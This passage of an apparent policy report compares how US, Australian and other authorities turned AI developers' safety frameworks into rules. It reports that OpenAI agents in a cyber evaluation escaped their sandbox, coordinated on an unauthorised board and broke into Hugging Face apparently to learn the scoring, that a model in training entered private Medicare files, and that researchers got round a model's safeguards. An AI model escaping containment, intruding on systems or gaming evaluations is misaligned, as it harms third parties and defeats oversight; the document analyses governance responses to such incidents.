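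Like OpenAI's plan, the order has the government test models before release without giving it the power to block their release. But OpenAI wanted CAISI to do the testing and developers to publish the results. The order has the NSA decide which models are covered, gives NIST only a consulting role and keeps the measurements classified. It considers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It also does not require audits or safety frameworks.

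Six weeks later, Hassabis used the same 30-day figure. He may have copied it to make his plan easier for the administration to accept, but he had briefed officials for months before publishing, so the figure could equally have come from the industry.

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). TechCentral reports that the department acted because researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they did this simply by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them.

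Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same, but it disabled both models worldwide. They returned after nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026). The Commerce Department had used export controls, which were designed mainly for physical goods. Anthropic said the negotiations followed no rules, protocol or playbook.

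Two days before the suspension, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Commerce was probably reacting to the researchers' findings, not his essay. It used that power without the restraints Anthropic had proposed: independent evaluation, equal treatment of equally capable models, and quick court review. If Anthropic was right about its rivals' models, the suspension did not meet the equal treatment condition.

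OpenAI had a milder experience with its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before the release, and De Mooy adds that for two weeks only selected customers could use the model. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive given the safety problems officials had found.

These episodes help explain why companies would ask for stricter rules than the administration was offering. Suppose a developer prefers a rule at 3 on the earlier scale of strictness. Without a law, it faces no restriction (a 0) seven times in ten and a sudden shutdown (a 10) the other three times. These outcomes are three and seven points from its preference, so the average distance is 4.2. A predictable rule at 6 would be only three points away, so the developer would willingly propose one. The administration may still prefer no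 such rule, because informal pressure lets it do nothing about most models and act forcefully against the few that alarm it.

### The case for informality and the case against secrecy

The agencies' framework was due at the start of August, and the White House says it will keep the framework secret. According to De Mooy, officials reportedly told CAISI, within days of the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. About 100 organisations had early access to the most capable models by then, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations.

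There is a reasonable case for an informal process. The NSA could begin reviewing models at once, while Congress might take years to pass a law. Officials can revise an informal framework within weeks when models change, and can share classified knowledge of hostile states' methods with developers. The tests also need some secrecy to work. If the NSA published its cyber benchmarks, attackers would learn which capabilities the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Hassabis wants hidden tests for much the same reason.

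De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some details should remain classified, but she objects to keeping the rules secret as well as the tests. She points out that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, so that a developer would know whether to expect one before it finished training a model.

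She also wants the government to publish its criteria for early access, explain each decision in writing, allow appeals to another authority, and report each year how many models it reviewed and with what results. None of these measures would reveal how to attack a computer system. Without them, officials could favour one company over another and nobody outside would know. Hospitals, banks and universities that build on a model would also have no warning that the government might switch it off, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

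The harder question is what should happen when the 30 days run out. De Mooy wants the model to go ahead unless the government names a legal authority for holding it back. OpenAI's blueprint and the SEC's procedure have similar defaults. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also lets models through when the reviewer is understaffed. The risk is greater for AI than for brokers' rules, because the SEC can later change a bad rule, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A reviewer could reduce the risk by starting the 30 days only when it has everything it needs to run the tests, though it could then delay a model by asking for more.

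Participation is officially voluntary, and a president cannot create a licensing regime by executive order. De Mooy thinks the companies cooperate because resisting would probably be worse for them than complying. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that after June the export controls were "a standing policy tool" against any company that became inconvenient. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's standards body would not stop the government from using those controls, so a developer could pass every test and still face another order like the one in June.

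### The break-in at Hugging Face

The arguments of June and July were mostly about what users might do with a new model after its release. But between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cyber evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which published an independent investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

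Hassabis published his plan the day after the attack ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so he could not have been responding to it. His proposed review would have come too late anyway, because it takes place shortly before release. OpenAI's June blueprint would have required companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", which these agents apparently were not. Anthropic's list of reportable incidents closely follows California's, so it would probably have missed the attack for the same reasons. The risk reports Anthropic proposed would at least have had to cover models used inside the company.

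OpenAI changed its position in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that developers should promptly notify any organisation whose security their models bypass "during development or evaluation" if the models then access, alter or destroy protected material. That describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. He also called for compulsory monitoring of models for misaligned behaviour, meaning that they pursue goals in ways that cross the limits people have set, and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned.

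Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the announcement to the company's agents going rogue. Lehane attributed OpenAI's new support for some state bills to a recent jump in capabilities. Both probably mattered, but the new duty to notify victims fits the incident much better than a general worry about capabilities.

### The voluntary answers of the autumn

Lehane also said that OpenAI would work on industry standards "with or without government support". On 15 September, the company announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. He had told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the companies had apparently not launched the body, and the administration had apparently not created the regulator in Bessent's plan.

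Trump had meanwhile dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reports. On 29 September, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

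The administration adopted the industry's idea of outside scrutiny but left out nearly everything that would have made it demanding. The accord doesn't create a common tester, as Hassabis's plan would, or give any agency the power to block a model, as Anthropic's would. OpenAI signed the accord, another voluntary commitment, three weeks after asking for "more than voluntary commitments". The accord may have been the most that the White House would accept. A company can consistently want a law and sign a weaker promise while it waits, but the promise also gives opponents a reason to say that the law is unnecessary.

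Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's work on the most advanced AI, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA arrangement from the supervisor's side. According to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the force called on companies on 9 October to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. This goes further than Lehane's proposal by covering all incidents and asking companies to repair the damage, but it is only a request, whereas Lehane had proposed a legal duty.

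A week later, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. They apply when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The October practices fill the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because they deal with what a model does in the developer's own tests, whereas the June order was about how dangerous a model could be in a user's hands.

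The agencies gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for in September, since monitoring and prompt reporting were the core of Lehane's proposal. But they again did not grant its request to make these measures compulsory. A company that discovers an escaped agent now has federal advice on what to do, but it can ignore that advice without being fined unless a state law or an older federal law applies.

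### Congress and the state laws

Only Congress could enact the mandatory national rules the companies say they want. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan proposals that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the best known bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. De Mooy describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap that the executive order left, by requiring transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, as in California. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make the Department of Commerce notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a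 serious incident. Members of Congress would no longer have to rely on the press or a company's goodwill to learn of one.

A federal law could also override, or preempt, the state laws. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Trump has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, and CSIS describes this as the government's stated goal. Obernolte supported an unsuccessful attempt in 2025 to suspend state AI laws for ten years.

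The effect of preemption depends on how strict the federal rule is. Suppose a state's rule is at 4 on the earlier scale and Congress passes one at 3. Without preemption, companies operating in that state still have to meet the stricter state rule, so the federal rule changes little. Preemption would lower their requirement to 3. If Congress instead passes a rule at 5, preemption lowers no standard at first, and it saves companies from having to meet the same duty in several forms. But states could no longer move to 6 when models became more dangerous, and only Congress or a federal agency could raise the standard.

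OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, and calls the three existing state laws the foundation for that law and "not its endpoint". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, which is stricter than any of the three state laws. Anthropic would also leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety, and adds in its detailed framework that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

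Each new state law makes the lack of a single national standard more expensive for companies that want one. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" relies on this pressure, but state laws could also make Congress less willing to act, because members who think the states are managing well have less reason to work on a federal bill. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the current Congress ends and any bill it has not passed lapses.

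## Australia: industry codes refused, and mandatory rules after an incident

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft a code, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, either registers it or refuses it and writes a binding standard in its place. The codes cover illegal and harmful content, such as images of child abuse, not catastrophic risk. AI developers did not draft the codes themselves, but the Commissioner's office names Google and Microsoft among the companies the associations represent. The Commissioner published her objections to the drafts, so outsiders can compare what she asked for with what the associations delivered.

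### The procedure and the legal test

The Commissioner first asks the associations for one section of the online industry, such as search engines or social media, to write a code. She may register it only if it meets several conditions explained in eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023). The associations must represent that section of the industry, and the code must apply to the companies in it and deal with their online activities. The code must also provide "appropriate community safeguards" for every matter it covers that is of substantial relevance to the community. This last condition gives the Commissioner a lot of discretion, and she based both of her refusals on it.

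If the eSafety Commissioner refuses an industry code, she can write a standard in its place. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), she must be satisfied that a standard is necessary or convenient to provide safeguards or to regulate the companies adequately, and she must consult the public first. Parliament can then disallow the standard within a set period.

A registered code is mandatory, unlike the EU's code of practice. For the codes registered in 2025, the maximum penalty is A$9.9 million, according to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). The associations therefore can't expect to avoid binding rules by proposing a weak code. They can mainly affect who writes the rules, what they contain and when they take effect.

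### Eight drafts and two refusals

In April 2022, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant asked eight sections of the industry for codes covering "class 1" material, which Australia's classification scheme bans. This material includes child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material and extreme violence. The industry associations submitted eight drafts that November. On 9 February 2023, she told them that none was likely to meet the legal test.

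Her letter on messaging, dating and gaming services made detailed objections. The legal one was that the draft covered "Australian end-users", defined by where people normally live, whereas the Act covers anyone who is in Australia. She also wanted every high-risk service, whatever its size, to detect and remove known child abuse material, and encrypted services to take on a version of this duty that allowed for their technical limits. She pointed out that the industry associations' draft, which would be binding, fell short of voluntary principles that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already endorsed.

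Inman Grant also warned that she intended to write a standard for any section whose code she refused. The associations resubmitted all eight codes by the end of March.

On 31 May she accepted five codes, which covered social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment, according to Communications Alliance (2023), one of the drafting associations. She postponed her decision on the search engine code and refused the other two. One covered messaging, dating and gaming, and the other covered "designated internet services", a very broad category that includes most websites and apps as well as file storage such as Apple's iCloud.

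The five accepted codes are closest to imposed modification, because the eSafety Commissioner had judged the first versions inadequate and accepted only the resubmitted ones. But the industry associations made the changes themselves, and some were minimal. In the search code, which she registered later, they kept the phrase "Australian end-users" but redefined it to mean end-users in Australia.

She gave three main reasons for refusing the code for websites, apps and storage, according to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023):

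- Storage services did not have to detect and remove known child abuse and pro-terror material.
- They did not have to invest in ways to disrupt such material, including new images that nobody had yet identified.
- Storage services that considered themselves unable to review users' files did not have to enforce their own policies.

The associations answered that they could not agree to Inman Grant's approach to detection because of privacy and the differences between services. She accepted that users expect their files to be private, but replied that widely used tools can find known material without reviewing what is in a file. An organisation that is legally allowed to view such images verifies one and gives it a digital fingerprint, called a hash. A storage company then compares the hashes of its users' files with a list of these hashes to find copies. This method doesn't find new images,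 so she also asked for investment in other tools.

Her third reason also matters for AI safety frameworks. A company could have published a policy against illegal files, declared itself unable to check for them and done nothing. Inman Grant objected to both weak and unenforced commitments, and the Act let her refuse a code for either reason. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not penalise weak commitments.

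Inman Grant had told the associations in writing what she would accept, but they still held out, which the earlier model doesn't predict. They may have objected to scanning so strongly that they preferred to have it imposed, since a company could then tell its customers that it had no choice. Disagreement among the associations may also have blocked a concession. Or they may have hoped for better terms in the public consultation on a standard, where they later won some exceptions.

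### The search code and generative AI

The search code failed because Microsoft and Google announced that they were adding generative AI to their search engines, which nobody had foreseen when the associations began writing the code. A search engine could now produce harmful material as well as find it. In eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, Inman Grant said the announcements had left her with a draft that was "clearly no longer fit for purpose".

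She invited the associations to revise the code, and they submitted a new version on 6 July 2023. After more comments from her office, they submitted another on 14 August. On 8 September she decided to register it, and it took effect in March 2024.

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the search code lists what the final version requires. Its definition of search now includes features that use AI, so every duty in the code applies to them. Search companies must also take appropriate steps to:

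- keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-written answers and summaries;
- improve their systems to reduce the risks from synthetic material that users can reach through search;
- make clear when a user is interacting with an AI feature.

Before adding a feature that significantly increases the risk of illegal material appearing, a company must review that risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it. This requirement resembles a small part of a frontier safety framework, except that a regulator decided whether its wording was good enough.

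The Digital Industry Group, an association that includes Google and Microsoft, said it was pleased with the approval. Its spokesperson told Lincoln Daily News that the code was "codifying best practices for industry". If the companies were already taking most of these steps, the code required little new work from them, which may explain why the associations agreed to these changes within months but never agreed to scanning.

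### What the standards added

In November 2023, Inman Grant published draft standards to replace the two refused codes, and registered the final versions in June 2024. They came into force on 22 December 2024, almost nineteen months after the refusals and a year after the first five codes. Storage and messaging companies therefore went a year longer without binding duties than social media companies. The European Commission can similarly write common specifications under the AI Act, but has apparently never done so.

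The standard that replaced the refused code for websites, apps and storage kept most of the code's categories. The associations had sorted services into three risk tiers, with separate categories for storage, business services and sites that specialise in pornography or gore. Inman Grant had called a tiered approach appropriate. She replaced the duties she found too weak and added categories for AI. None of the categories in her summary of the refused code concerns generative AI, and AI was not among her main reasons for refusing the code.

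eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) on the final standard describes the new category of "high impact" generative AI services. It covers services that lack sufficient controls against producing pornographic or illegal material, such as some apps that "nudify" photographs. Their providers have to prevent the service from producing child exploitation or pro-terror material, test their models regularly and promptly fix the problems they find. They must also check training data, prompts and outputs for child abuse material, and warn users who look for it that this may be a crime.

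Platforms such as Hugging Face, which let users upload AI models for others to download, have lighter duties. They must ban the use of their service for illegal material, require uploaders to reduce the risk that a model will generate child exploitation or pro-terror material, and act when someone breaks these terms.

A service with good enough controls is not "high impact", so a developer can avoid the stricter duties by making its service safer. But providers classify their own services, at least at first, so a company that overrates its filters may wrongly conclude that the stricter duties don't apply to it. The Commissioner partly addressed this by requiring providers to tell her office about changes that make a service significantly more likely to generate high-impact material.

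### What the Commissioner gave up after consultation

Inman Grant received 51 written submissions on the two draft standards and held two meetings, one with industry and one with civil society groups and academics. She then softened several duties in the standard for websites, apps and storage, including some for AI companies, according to a second eSafety *Fact sheet* (2024).

| Subject | Draft, November 2023 | Final standard, June 2024 |
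|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply AI models to businesses | Duties to have terms of use, disrupt misuse and report on compliance | None of these duties, and the lowest risk tier |
| Platforms for sharing models | Duties that included funding safety staff and a development programme | Five of these duties removed |
| Reports by those platforms | The number of models that could foreseeably generate child abuse or pro-terror material | The number of models found to break the platform's terms on such material |
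| Exceptions to detecting known material | Only if detection is not technically feasible | Also if it is not reasonably practicable, would create a security weakness or would weaken end-to-end encryption |

The changes that matter most to frontier developers are those for model suppliers. A company that sells a pre-trained model for businesses to build into their own services has only minimal duties as a supplier, such as keeping records and answering requests for risk assessments. The Commissioner limited these duties while the market developed and the government considered broader regulation. This left most of the responsibility with the companies that build services on a model, though some risks, such as illegal images in the training data, are easier for the model's developer to address.

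The new reporting rule is easier to follow but reveals less. Platforms had argued they could not tell which models might foreseeably produce illegal images. Now they count only models they have found to break their terms, so a platform that looks less carefully will report a smaller number.

A provider can't claim an exception to the detection requirement merely because scanning files is expensive, since it must weigh the cost against the severity of the harm. If an exception applies, the provider must take other appropriate action. InnovationAus reporter How concluded in *eSafety mandates file scanning technology, but offers flexibility* that the Commissioner had not backed down on scanning itself.

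On pro-terror material, however, storage companies ended up with a weaker duty than the one she had asked them to accept in the code. They have to look for known material only if they suspect that a user is storing it and several people have used the account. On child abuse material, they got much the same duty that they had resisted. Some changes made the standard stricter. For example, high-risk services must let a different person review a disputed decision on a user's report.

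### The second round of codes

The associations then wrote nine more codes to protect children from material that is legal for adults, including pornography and content about suicide and self-harm. This time the Commissioner refused none. She first registered three, for search engines, hosting and internet providers, and eSafety reported that she had asked for more safety commitments in the others. She registered the rest in September 2025, as the associations announced in *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025).

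These codes classify companies by the service they provide, so the rules for a chatbot depend on where people use it. A chatbot built into a search engine would probably fall under the search code. One with its own website or app would normally be a designated internet service, because the Act defines that category broadly. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore have to keep some sexual or self-harm content away from children under rules not written mainly for AI.

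The associations may have conceded more in the second round because Inman Grant had shown that she would write a standard if she had to. The subject had also changed, from searching private files to mainly checking users' ages. HSF Kramer notes that age checks raise privacy concerns of their own, but the associations evidently found them easier to accept.

### The intrusion into the Medicare portal

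While the Commissioner was regulating content, the government changed its mind twice about wider AI rules. In 2024 it was considering mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. In its next national plan, it dropped that idea and relied on existing laws, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. By August 2026 it was moving from voluntary standards to mandatory Australian AI Standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) adds that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will coordinate the design of the standards.

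In June 2026, an OpenAI model that was still in training entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the model got past restrictions and into a section that held private files. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day.

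Ministers announced the choice of mandatory standards before they knew about the intrusion, so the incident cannot explain that choice. But it probably affected what they proposed for frontier AI. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the new duties as the government's response to the intrusion.

On 10 November, the government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The same day, it released the 18 recommendations of a review of the intrusion and accepted them all. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour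 and on cyber incidents caused by AI agents, as well as changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct.

### Six duties

The government would create a new regulator to enforce six duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies that break these duties would face "significant penalties".

| Proposed duty | Relation to developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Keeps a standard part of the frameworks |
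| Identify and manage serious risks | Keeps their central purpose |
| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Keeps the format itself |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Goes beyond them, because developers usually decide what role outsiders have |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Goes beyond them, by creating a duty to the state |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Goes beyond them, because developers normally decide when to change a framework |

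The government has not said whether developers or the regulator will set the risk thresholds in the frameworks that developers publish. If each developer sets its own, Australia will have adopted the developers' model in outline and added outside checks, as the EU did in its code. If the regulator sets them, companies will keep the format but no longer make the most important decision in it.

The government has also chosen a different procedure from the Online Safety Act's. Each of the six duties reflects a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister on 12 October. The government now plans to consult on the details, and has not announced a stage at which the industry would write the first draft. Companies would comment on the government's text instead of having to agree on their own, so they could not delay the rules by submitting an inadequate code.

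Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space", although the EU and California already had binding rules for frontier developers. Australia's proposed incident reports could cover more than those required by California's SB 53. The Australian review specifically recommended reports on misaligned behaviour and AI cyber incidents, whereas SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the Medicare intrusion because nobody was reportedly hurt.

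### What is undecided

The government has published no draft law or starting date. According to Piper Alderman, the government still has to define a frontier company, a serious risk and a reportable incident. It might define frontier companies by training compute, model capability, revenue or something else. It also has to set the penalties and decide whether directors could be personally liable and how much access evaluators would get to confidential models.

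The meaning of "rapidly" may matter most for an incident like the one in June. If the deadline runs from when the developer notices the intrusion, as in the EU code, a report can be on time even though the victim has known nothing for months. The government could instead run the deadline from the intrusion itself, but it would then punish companies for not reporting things they didn't know about. A separate duty to monitor agents would address the delay more directly, and the duty to maintain security controls during development could include one.

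How the government may use the information it receives is also unsettled. The committee wanted to expand "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use information against the company that volunteered it. Such protections encourage openness, because a developer that expects a fine for admitting a mistake has a reason to keep quiet. But they could also let a careless company shield itself by confessing early. They make most sense for near misses that the law doesn't require anyone to report, since a company that must report an incident needs less encouragement. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not include them among the six duties.

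OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had apparently not responded publicly to the announcement by early December 2026. OpenAI had asked Congress in September for a duty to notify the victims of such intrusions, so opposing a similar duty in Australia would be awkward. The company also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government, because it is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney.

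Developers have been clearer about copyright. The committee reported that frontier companies see Australia's copyright arrangements as a barrier to training models there, and it recommended that the government examine those arrangements. The November announcement left out both copyright and the disclosure of training data, but the government could still deal with both in the same legislation. If it does, companies may be negotiating over safety duties and access to Australian books and music at the same time.

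## What decides between adoption, modification and replacement

Most authorities kept the developers' idea of a safety framework and argued about what to attach to it. The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Drafted by / approved by | Fallback after a refusal | Kept | Added or removed | When the text changed | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments, from company practice / governments and companies | No rule | Assessment, thresholds, safeguards, stopping rule | Publication added; notices to government dropped | Before signing | Nobody |
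| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts / AI Office and AI Board | Common rules written by the Commission | Risk tiers that companies define | Outside evaluators and reporting deadlines added; discrimination made optional | Between drafts, then by interpretation in 2026 | European Commission |
| EN 18286, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC / European Commission | Common specifications, or a delay | Links to ISO/IEC 42001 | Focus on risks to people added | Before submission | Authorities under the AI Act |
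| California's SB 53, 2025 | Legislators / governor | No state rule | Developers' frameworks and thresholds | Fines added; SB 1047's audits and duty of care dropped | Between two bills, after a veto | Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 | Legislators / governor | No state rule | SB 53's structure | Office with power to write rules added; ban on dangerous releases dropped | After passage | Attorney general and the new office |
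| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Legislators / governor | No state rule | SB 53's structure | Yearly audit added; liability shield refused | Before passage | Attorney general |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Unclear, after developers' proposals / president and six companies | No federal law, occasional export controls | Outside auditors | Power to block a release left out | After the proposals | Nobody |
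| Two Australian online safety codes, 2023–24 | Industry associations / eSafety Commissioner | The Commissioner's own standard | Most service categories | Scanning duties and AI categories added | After refusal | eSafety Commissioner |
| Australian frontier duties, proposed 2026 | Government / Parliament | Existing law | Published frameworks | Outside evaluation and incident reports added | No draft law yet | A new regulator |

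### What authorities kept and what they changed

The answers differ by provision as well as by law. Three of the texts divide like this:

| Provision | EU code | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework format | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Capability thresholds | Adopted, with an imposed duty to make them measurable | Adopted | Adopted |
| Outside checks | Imposed, with two exceptions | Adopted: the developer describes what it does | Imposed: a yearly audit |
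| Incident reports | Imposed, with deadlines | Imposed, with deadlines | Imposed, with deadlines |

Under all three texts, the developer still chooses its own thresholds. Authorities were much readier to impose deadlines and outside checks.

Only Australia fully replaced proposed codes, and it did so for two codes on illegal content. Even then, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant kept most of the associations' categories of service and replaced duties within them.

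### Four explanations

In the model of proposal and refusal, an authority accepts more from a developer when writing its own rule would be a heavy burden. This explains well why authorities treat some provisions differently from others. A legislature can write a 72-hour deadline in one sentence, but defining how much help with a biological weapon is too much would require tests, people who can run them and a view on how much risk is acceptable.

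The same explanation fits two state bills poorly. New York's legislature had already written and passed a ban on dangerous releases before Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed, and California's SB 1047 was also finished when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The explanation could cover both cases if the political trouble of signing counted as a cost. But if anything that stops an authority counts as a cost, the explanation would fit any outcome and so couldn't predict one.

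One factor is whether the regulator has a credible fallback. Inman Grant told the Australian associations that she would write a standard for any section whose code she refused, and five of the eight resubmitted codes satisfied her within two months. The European standards committee also gave the Commission what it wanted on quality management. Both Inman Grant and the Commission could refuse a text without asking a parliament for new powers.

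The two refused Australian codes count against this explanation, because those associations had received the same warning and still held out. Britain also counts against it, because a government with a large majority could have turned the Seoul promises into law but left them as they were. A fallback evidently works only if the authority is willing to use it, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it is until someone refuses to comply.

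In the United States, the fallback seems to have changed what developers proposed more than how the government responded. Within three months of the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, but the White House still offered a voluntary accord.

When developers disagree, an authority may find it easiest to adopt what all of them can accept. Illinois is the best example. OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills on liability, and legislators passed a third bill that left out both companies' contested provisions.

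Companies divided in much the same way over California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic was the most favourable large developer both times, and OpenAI and Meta were critical both times. The governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so the division can't explain the different outcomes. Agreement among developers is not enough to produce a law either. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release, but Congress passed no law requiring this. In Brussels, the drafters kept a requirement for outside evaluators even though a trade association for large technology companies opposed the external risk assessments.

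Public incidents seem to affect what a rule covers more than whether it is binding. OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 and into Hugging Face in July. Australia then proposed binding duties, but its ministers had chosen mandatory standards before they learned of the intrusion. The American government published voluntary practices after the break-ins, and California, New York and the EU had all settled their texts before either one. After the break-ins, Australian and American officials turned to what agents do during training and testing, which earlier texts had mostly neglected.

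A new capability can have a similar effect even without an incident. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a mandatory review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, wanted models "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order that followed in June was voluntary.

None of the four explanations fits every case. The effort of writing is the most useful for predicting which provisions an authority will leave unchanged, and a credible fallback is the most useful for predicting whether the drafters will concede on the rest.

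### The cases are not independent

These cases also influenced each other, which weakens any test that treats them as independent. CSIS compared six American state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency proposal by Anthropic, and found four shared elements: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

CSIS attributes the similarity to people and companies that took part in several processes. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the California experts' report. The same few developers commented in almost every process.

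CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because bills elsewhere quickly moved towards it once California had enacted it. This fits the explanation based on effort and political risk, though the first drafts of these laws do not. A finished law from another state takes little work to copy, and copying it brings little political risk because companies already have to comply with it. But copying can weaken a stricter bill as well as fill a gap. New York gave up its release ban for California's wording, while Illinois used that wording as a base and added an audit.

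The texts differ much more in which models and harms they cover. The EU's computing-power threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of California's. CSIS counts three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more above only the EU's, citing May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used. American bills concentrate on mass casualties and damage above $1 billion, whereas the EU also covers violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

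CSIS found that none of the newer bills kept SB 1047's shutdown duty. Whistleblower protection, which costs companies little, remained in most of them. A regulator that adopts the elements these bills share still has to decide how many developers and harms to cover, and that decision can make the same framework duty broad or narrow.

### China as an outside case

A country whose rules developed separately would be a better check. China is the obvious candidate because its leading developers have not followed the American pattern, in which developers publish frameworks that later become law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published safety framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised one at Seoul. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, thinks the three companies' ratings largely reflect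 Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership.

If Chinese authorities wrote technical standards before any developer proposed a text, they made none of the four responses, which all require a proposal. That would also be evidence against the idea that regulators must borrow from developers because the subject is too hard. But the absence of published frameworks doesn't establish who drafted first. Company engineers may have helped to write the Chinese standards as committee members, as they do in Europe. The standards may also cover subjects easier to regulate than catastrophic risk. Until someone compares the dates and the membership of the drafting groups, the Chinese case can't confirm or refute the pattern.

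### Capture or borrowed knowledge

When a law leaves the main choices to the companies it regulates, critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends to drift towards what industry prefers, because a concentrated industry has more money than the diffuse public and more to gain from influencing each rule. The drift is stronger where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than officials, and both are true of AI.

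Others, including Schuett and colleagues, draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap in knowledge. They argue that an authority that ignores what developers know will write worse rules. Anthropic gave a similar reason for endorsing SB 53, praising the bill for preserving developers' flexibility in how they implement safety measures. A critic could cite that praise as evidence of regulatory capture.

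The two sides disagree mainly about whether an authority can check what companies tell it. Developers' knowledge is a resource for an authority that can check it, but one that can't has to trust people who would gain from misleading it. Schuett and colleagues advise authorities to build their own expertise as well as borrow from companies' texts, so an authority that borrows the texts but postpones building expertise follows only part of their advice.

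A third position is that capture is a reason to avoid a central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and that many other groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would also try to influence such a regulator. But private certifiers who compete for developers' fees are also open to industry influence, as the early version of California's SB 813 showed.

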